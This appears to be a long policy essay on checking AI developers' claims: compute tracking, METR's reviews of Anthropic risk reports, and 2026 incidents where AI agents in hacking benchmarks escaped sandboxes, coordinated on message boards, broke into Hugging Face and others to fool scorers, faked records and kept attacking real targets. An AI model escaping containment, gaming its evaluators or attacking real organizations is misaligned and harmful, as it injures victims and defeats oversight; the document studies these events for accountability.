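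The methods are also at very different stages of development. Governments already use satellites, customs records and informants to check other agreements. Inspections have a long history in nuclear arms control, but counting missiles is easier than working out what a data center has been computing. Baker and colleagues conclude that important parts of the chip-based layers still have to be built and tested against determined attackers.

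### Undeclared chips

A registry could track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner, much as the New START treaty gave every missile an identification number. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an international body could compare their production records with what inspectors find in data centers.

Many chips were sold before any registry existed. If there are 10 million of them and inspectors cannot account for 1%, then 100,000 are missing. If the missing chips were all in one place and as fast as DeepSeek's, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. About 9,700 such chips could do it in a year, using less than 14 megawatts.

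Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. backslashN worried that Kaplan's statement was bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would have countries share improvements in algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. That assumption fails if a small cluster is enough.

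Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it with newer methods would take about a third of that, or 10²⁶. Matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. A government with a few thousand hidden chips could complete a project of that size in a couple of years, but the countries working in the open might be well ahead by then.

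## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a disaster. A company can only argue for this claim, because it can't be proven cryptographically the way a company can prove which model gave an answer. METR has reviewed several of these reports since 2025. It has generally agreed that the risk was low but has become more critical of Anthropic's evidence.

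### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's pilot report, from the summer of 2025, was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to carry out sabotage, could not hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

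METR mostly examined the argument instead of running new tests. Its reviewers read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and some private test data. A draft of their review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the final review, in October 2025, listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading it. METR thought a model might learn in training to pursue a bad goal without writing about it, and to recognize a safety test without saying so. Anthropic's tests could then miss the problem. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

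### The assurance checklist

A reviewer cannot learn some important facts by testing a model, because they concern how the developer trained it. METR therefore gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny with a short explanation. They included the following:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its scores on dangerous capabilities.
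- Anthropic had not penalized the model for writing about deception or other bad behavior in its reasoning.
- Nobody had seen the model do badly on a test on purpose.
- METR's access was good enough to get about the same performance from the model as Anthropic could.

The checklist makes it harder for a company to mislead a reviewer by staying silent, since the company has to either disclose a problem or make a specific false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, who might notice a false one.

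METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account matched the checklist. If one in ten employees with relevant knowledge could have exposed a false answer, interviewing one of them at random would have had a 10% chance of finding such a person. METR would have needed 22 interviews for a 90% chance. Both figures assume random selection, whereas Anthropic asked for volunteers.

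The checklist uncovered an honest mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. METR could not publish the answers, so the public knows about this correction only from METR's description.

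METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic had supplied the documents, answered the checklist and recruited the volunteers. METR could not directly verify some figures, such as the estimated growth between models in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. The reviewers compared the redacted and full versions and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly about training methods, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR thought they were reasonable but recommended summarizing some missing information about differences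 between models, and Anthropic added more detail.

### Weak evidence for a plausible conclusion

In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it called several of the supporting claims weak. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

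In its next review, in May, METR examined a different claim, which Anthropic had made in its February 2026 risk report: that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Anthropic based this partly on the staff survey whose sample and framing METR criticized. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

The miscount probably mattered less than the small sample. In an invented example, 19 employees say the model cannot do a researcher's job and a twentieth doesn't answer. If the 19 are a random sample, up to about 14.6% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Wrongly counting the twentieth as a negative answer lowers that limit only to 13.9%. But the mistake favored Anthropic's conclusion, and a reader of the published summary could not have spotted it.

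METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a field.

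In both reviews, METR relied partly on what happened after the model's release. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders don't get this evidence for models that a company uses only internally.

The February report contained no passages marked as redacted. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

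### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

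The August report covered the models Anthropic had by July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. On a test made from Anthropic's research, Model 2 succeeded at 62.8% of the tasks and human researchers at 85%, according to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

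In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speedup implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

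Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the true factor was 1.97. The company also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports saying the factor was below two. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, even though that difference determines whether the company has crossed its own threshold. A public reader could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, because only the private version showed how close the estimate was to two.

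METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and concluded that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published that review on November 5, 2026, together with a much larger assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

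The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one score. In simplified form:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

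That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in the models' scores. METR also analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, such as with different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index alone does not establish that there was much.

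The estimate also depends on whether Anthropic's earlier rate was typical. In the same example, if the normal rate was 13 points a year and Anthropic had been in a slow period at 10, the acceleration relative to the normal rate would be only about 1.5. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

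Including private data on more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The internal models make that explanation harder to believe.

Most of the METR team concluded, after also considering evidence METR could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

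### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of a doubling means that AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times the old rate. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about what had caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that AI let people try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Brinsa reports that another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

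In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, gives a reason why this could be true even if the company as a whole is only twice as fast.

Suppose progress is s + c, where s comes from better methods and c from more training compute. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, better methods have to contribute 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If compute used to contribute 0.5 to 1 times as much as better methods, that factor is 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup came from AI.

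Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and that computing power doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

The poll results are therefore compatible with METR's estimate but add little support for it. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

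### Redactions, a dropped check and a job offer

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redactions covered most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of what might slow the research down. METR listed in a table what it could and could not discuss.

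According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other developers, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR had called Anthropic's redactions reasonable in October 2025. This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

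The original plan included a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a harmless reason, but outsiders still have only its word for the split. Dean and Larsen's proposed database of computing jobs would let auditors check the split.

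METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that other AI companies have also given it access and tokens. One member of the team had a more direct conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The prospect of a job can influence a reviewer, as contracts did at China's air-monitoring stations, and only a few organizations employ people who can do this kind of assessment.

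### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to go public while METR finished the assessment. In the week METR published, the company said in its securities filing, the S-1, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated research. Cotra argued on November 6 that METR's findings meant Anthropic had probably crossed it already. On November 10, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

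Outsiders cannot tell how much METR's report influenced the change. The filing may have mattered too, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, and a voluntary risk report carries less of that danger. The explanation also lets Anthropic say that it has met the threshold without accepting that its July models had, since the rule counts expected as well as observed progress.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

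Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence the findings deserve. A level 1 audit covers particular systems over a limited time, and the auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company provides. This roughly matched the best practice when they wrote. At level 2, the auditor examines the organization as well as its models and sees enough internal evidence to depend less on the company's statements. At level 3, the auditor has deeper access for longer and can test most of the important assumptions directly. Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning the checks are continuous and strong enough to catch deliberate deception, so rival governments could rely on them. They recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

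METR's October 2025 review fits level 1, and so does a lighter review from a year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers for the later one worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything, but the power to veto makes even favorable reviews less convincing, because the public might never learn about an unfavorable one.

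The November assessment comes close to level 2. The team spent weeks inside the company and compared interviews with internal data, but it examined a much narrower question than the safety of the whole organization. The assessment falls well short of level 3 because Anthropic could refuse requests and drop a planned check. None of METR's reviews approaches level 4, at which a checker would no longer have to assume the company was cooperating honestly.

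### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

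The companies had less control over this report than Anthropic had over the earlier reviews. They could redact their own private information, but they had no right to approve the public report and received a draft only as a courtesy, a week before publication. OpenAI's outside assessors, by contrast, need the company's approval for what they publish. OpenAI's external testing includes methodology reviews, in which outsiders judge a company's tests and reasoning without repeating the tests. METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic was similar.

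The four companies could still avoid an unwelcome result, because METR let any participant leave silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and then left, so they may get too favorable an impression of the industry from the four that stayed.

METR also openly said that it needs to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. Leaving out such claims is ordinary good practice, but METR gave its relationship with the companies as one of its reasons, and readers cannot see the borderline cases.

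### Government evaluators inside the companies

A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators with a legal right of access would not need a company's invitation, and the company could not withdraw if it disliked their findings. This would remove the weakness METR describes in its own arrangements.

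Resident evaluators could also become less independent, because they would work beside the company's staff for months, depend on them to explain unfamiliar systems, and might hope to work there later. Moving evaluators between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards would help, but the job restrictions would make it harder for the government to compete with companies for a small number of experts. A government that wants its country to lead in AI also has its own reasons to play down a problem.

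The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as it used to, as METR estimates, and the pace holds, it would make almost three years of progress at its old rate in those 18 months. Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations could start sooner, but it is voluntary, so the company could end it at any time.

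### Trusting a reviewer with secret evidence

Mowshowitz would have preferred a less heavily redacted report but accepts the redactions if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment. METR's access has been useful. In 2025 it led Anthropic to correct a checklist answer, and in 2026 it revealed how close the private estimate was to two. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, including that the February report did not support its own claim.

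Even an honest and independent reviewer can misread the evidence. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. An inspector weighing a container of plutonium has much less room for judgment. Another group of experts might have settled on 1.4 from the same data, and the public can't check whether they would have.

Readers can't easily correct for bias either, because they don't know which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Fast progress might attract investors to the share sale, but it could also persuade lawmakers to regulate the company. METR's interests are similarly mixed. It needs continued access to companies, but alarming findings are likely to get more attention from donors and the public.

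Anthropic has less reason to withhold the evidence from a second reviewer who agreed to keep it confidential than from the public, because rival developers could read anything it published. That reviewer could publish a separate estimate without revealing the data, and if it differed greatly from METR's, readers would have reason to trust both less. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors.

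On November 27, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the material from the public, but that it could still be shared with Parliament in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

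## Accounts of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Risk reports mostly cover disasters that have not happened, but in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real organizations while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. Some of the victims kept their own records, so outsiders could compare a developer's account of an incident with the victim's.

The best-documented break-in took place in July at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit flaws in software, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. They then got into Hugging Face using login credentials that people had left exposed online.

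### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Three days later, it disclosed the intrusion to the public in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

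In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side. OpenAI also wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the July 19 alert, but that alert was about a different attack and came six days after the one on Hugging Face had ended. A reader could easily have thought that OpenAI caught the agents while they were attacking Hugging Face.

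OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which it described in a technical report on August 26. On June 27 its staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package software as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked the software offline, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the software down, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

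The July 21 post mentioned none of this, though OpenAI called its findings preliminary. A company has little reason to invent missed warnings, so the later account is fairly credible about the ones it describes, but readers still can't tell whether there were others.

### What the agents were after

In its first account, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test. Hugging Face came to the same view in a detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. OpenAI's first account did not mention that the agents had communicated with each other. Its researchers disclosed the message board on August 5, Fortune (2026) reported.

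OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked rather than for answers.

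Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, so there was no legitimate solution to steal for those targets. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that proves success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. According to the investigators, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

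Hugging Face's servers recorded what the agents did there but not their reasoning or their messages to each other, so finding out why the agents attacked required reading OpenAI's records.

### The records METR saw

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI selected the records and set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The first batch of records was about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that helped in less obvious ways could have been missing from that batch.

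After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first batch. This time, it included all transcripts of the two models' ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board's location. Selecting transcripts by a simple rule like this gives a company less room to leave out awkward cases.

To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. The sample came from OpenAI's copy of the board, so the test could not detect anything missing from that copy.

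The agents may have altered some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results from experiments in deceiving the scorer. The fakes were small and obvious, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted any.

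Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes described malicious behavior too charitably, and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A model from another developer, run on OpenAI's premises, would at least have had no part in the incident. Hugging Face had analyzed its own logs with an open-weight model because commercial models refused to process the attack data.

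The investigation did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the May message boards, and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations that trace such behavior to its cause, and acknowledged that one could take weeks or months.

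### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its own, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest was from April. Anthropic reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reached two of the three victims by then, and neither had noticed anything.

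Anthropic's review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and disclosed the incident on September 9. Preparing for an outside review had made Anthropic's own count more complete.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

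The company changed its explanation too. In July it mainly blamed a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation and had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. In September it withdrew that explanation and said instead that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

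Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting models from points in the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Another model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism, but it continued in most of the reruns.

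Anthropic's July post described the events mostly accurately but was too generous about their cause. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published the post six days after finding them. It later released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can judge that case. They still depend on Anthropic and on METR's planned investigation for the other three.

### Britain, Meta and Google

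Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a project maintainer refused it.

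Unlike the companies, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It published its findings within a week. Anthropic does not include this incident among its four, although its model took most of the actions.

Meta and Google disclosed their incidents only after journalists found out about them. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, after The Information published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. According to Willison, who keeps a running list of such incidents, Google knew by July but confirmed it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said disclosure wasn't warranted because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

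| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed it | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | The victim, then OpenAI | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, in July | Anthropic on July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic on September 9 |
| AISI's test | July 25–28 | AISI, on July 28 | AISI on August 4 |
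| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | The press, then Meta on August 5 |
| Google | May | Unclear, but Google knew by July | Google in September, after a press inquiry |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | The researchers, in September |

RubyGems, in the last row, distributes software written in the Ruby language. Some of the same researchers had also found OpenAI agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorized edits by OpenAI agents.

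### Victims as witnesses

A victim's logs are useful evidence because the AI company does not control them. If OpenAI had denied involvement, it would have had to explain why its server's name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure is especially valuable because the company wrote it before it knew who was responsible. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions in more detail, but by then OpenAI was helping with the analysis, and most of that detail came from logs the agents had left on an outside machine, which Hugging Face matched with its own logs.

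Victims also have a reason to play down an incident, since customers may leave a platform that lost their data. Logs help only if someone reads them. The victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the break-ins, and Wikimedia found the agents' activity only when it searched for it.

When agents attack only the company that runs them, no outside victim has logs. The public knows about the missed alert of June 27 because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired it. The Anthropic and Meta break-ins, Google's three and one of OpenAI's all involved tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Its records could provide a check on all four companies, but not a fully independent one, because Irregular has its own reputation to protect.

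### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of unreported incidents from two lists:

N ≈ a × b ÷ m

Here a is the number of incidents that companies reported, b is the number that outsiders reported, m is the number on both lists, and N is the estimated total.

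Suppose companies reported 12 break-ins and outsiders reported 10, with 6 on both lists. The companies reported 6 of the outsiders' 10 incidents, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all incidents, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about four are missing from both.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Meta and Google broke this assumption by confirming incidents after journalists asked. If three of the six matches happened that way, the companies would have reported only 9 incidents on their own, with 3 matches. The estimate is then 9 × 10 ÷ 3, or 30, and the number of incidents missing from both lists rises from 4 to 14. Severe incidents are also more likely to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither, which again makes the estimate too low. Researchers who search specifically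 for undisclosed incidents have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high.

Someone also has to decide which reports describe the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and two of its entries apparently describe the Meta break-in. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says there was no damage, but *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered the other company's systems. In the first example, counting one such duplicate as an eleventh outside report with no match would raise the estimate from 20 to 22.

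The real lists from 2026 are too short for a useful estimate. Hugging Face is the only clear case in which the company and an outsider each found evidence without being told, and a second such match would halve the estimate. Even with longer lists, the method could not count incidents that stayed inside a company, because outsiders had no chance of reporting them.

### California's lawsuit

A court can order a company to hand over records it would not show a reviewer. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for staff messages about the June 27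 alert or records of the May and July 19 activity that METR's investigation excluded.

OpenAI can object to these requests, but a judge would decide. Destroying or hiding evidence can bring penalties. The company may be able to withhold some of CrowdStrike's work, because it hired the firm to assist its lawyers. The court could also keep trade secrets and security details confidential, so the state's lawyers might see far more than the public does. If the two sides settle early, most of the documents may never become public.

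## Rules that reward or punish incident reports

California could sue OpenAI because the attack on Hugging Face was already public. For incidents that no outsider has noticed, a government depends on the company to report them. A company that does will face consequences such as legal bills, bad publicity and perhaps a fine. It can avoid these by staying silent, unless somebody finds out.

### When reporting is cheaper than silence

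Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when reporting is the better choice. A company that cares only about its average costs will report if:

r ≤ p × F

Here r is the penalty for an incident the company reports, F is the penalty if it is caught concealing the incident, and p is the chance of getting caught. If p is 20% and F is $10 million, concealing an incident costs the company $2 million on average, so it will report the incident if r is $2 million or less.

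A regulator that sets r just below $2 million gets the report without making incidents much cheaper for the company, because it expects to pay about $2 million either way. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that the regulator doesn't have to track down companies that come forward, and that those companies pay a known amount instead of risking a large one.

Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so with the same 20% chance of getting caught, a company that stays silent would pay at most $200,000 on average. The law sets no fine for having an incident and reporting it. But if reporting would cost the company more than $200,000 in lawyers, investigations and lost customers, it may still save money by staying silent.

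That calculation overstates the benefit of silence, because a company that gets caught also suffers bad publicity, and usually more than if it had reported the incident. Suppose the publicity would cost $5 million whether the company reported the incident or was caught hiding it. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, reporting is cheaper only if being caught would also cost more than $19 million in lost trust. A cover-up could easily cost a large AI company that much, but the fine lowers the threshold by only $1 million. Many companies also obey the law without doing this calculation.

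### Penalties that discourage looking

Kaplow and Shavell's condition assumes that the company knows about the incident. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its old logs contain a reportable incident, and that reporting one would cost $2 million. Searching the logs would then cost the company an average of $600,000, plus staff time. If it doesn't search, it can truthfully say that it has nothing to report.

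In 1994, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made a similar argument about corporate crime. A company that investigates its own employees makes the government more likely to find their crimes, so heavy penalties on the company can lead it to investigate less.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) see the same danger in AI laws. A company that has to report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments if the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 has this weakness. It requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must also publish and follow safety frameworks that cover this risk, but they write the frameworks themselves. A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep certain logs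 and search them regularly.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more hopeful argument. Suppose three companies had 0, 5 and 10 incidents, and customers know these numbers but not which company had which. If no company discloses its record, customers assume that each had 5. The company with 0 then publishes its record to stand out. Customers now expect an average of 7.5 from the other two, so the company with 5 publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the last company had 10, even if it publishes nothing.

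This works only if each company knows its own record and can prove it cheaply. Customers also have to know that the company has the information, notice that it is silent, and assume the worst, which people often don't do. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in a laboratory experiment that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information, and that withholding it was therefore profitable.

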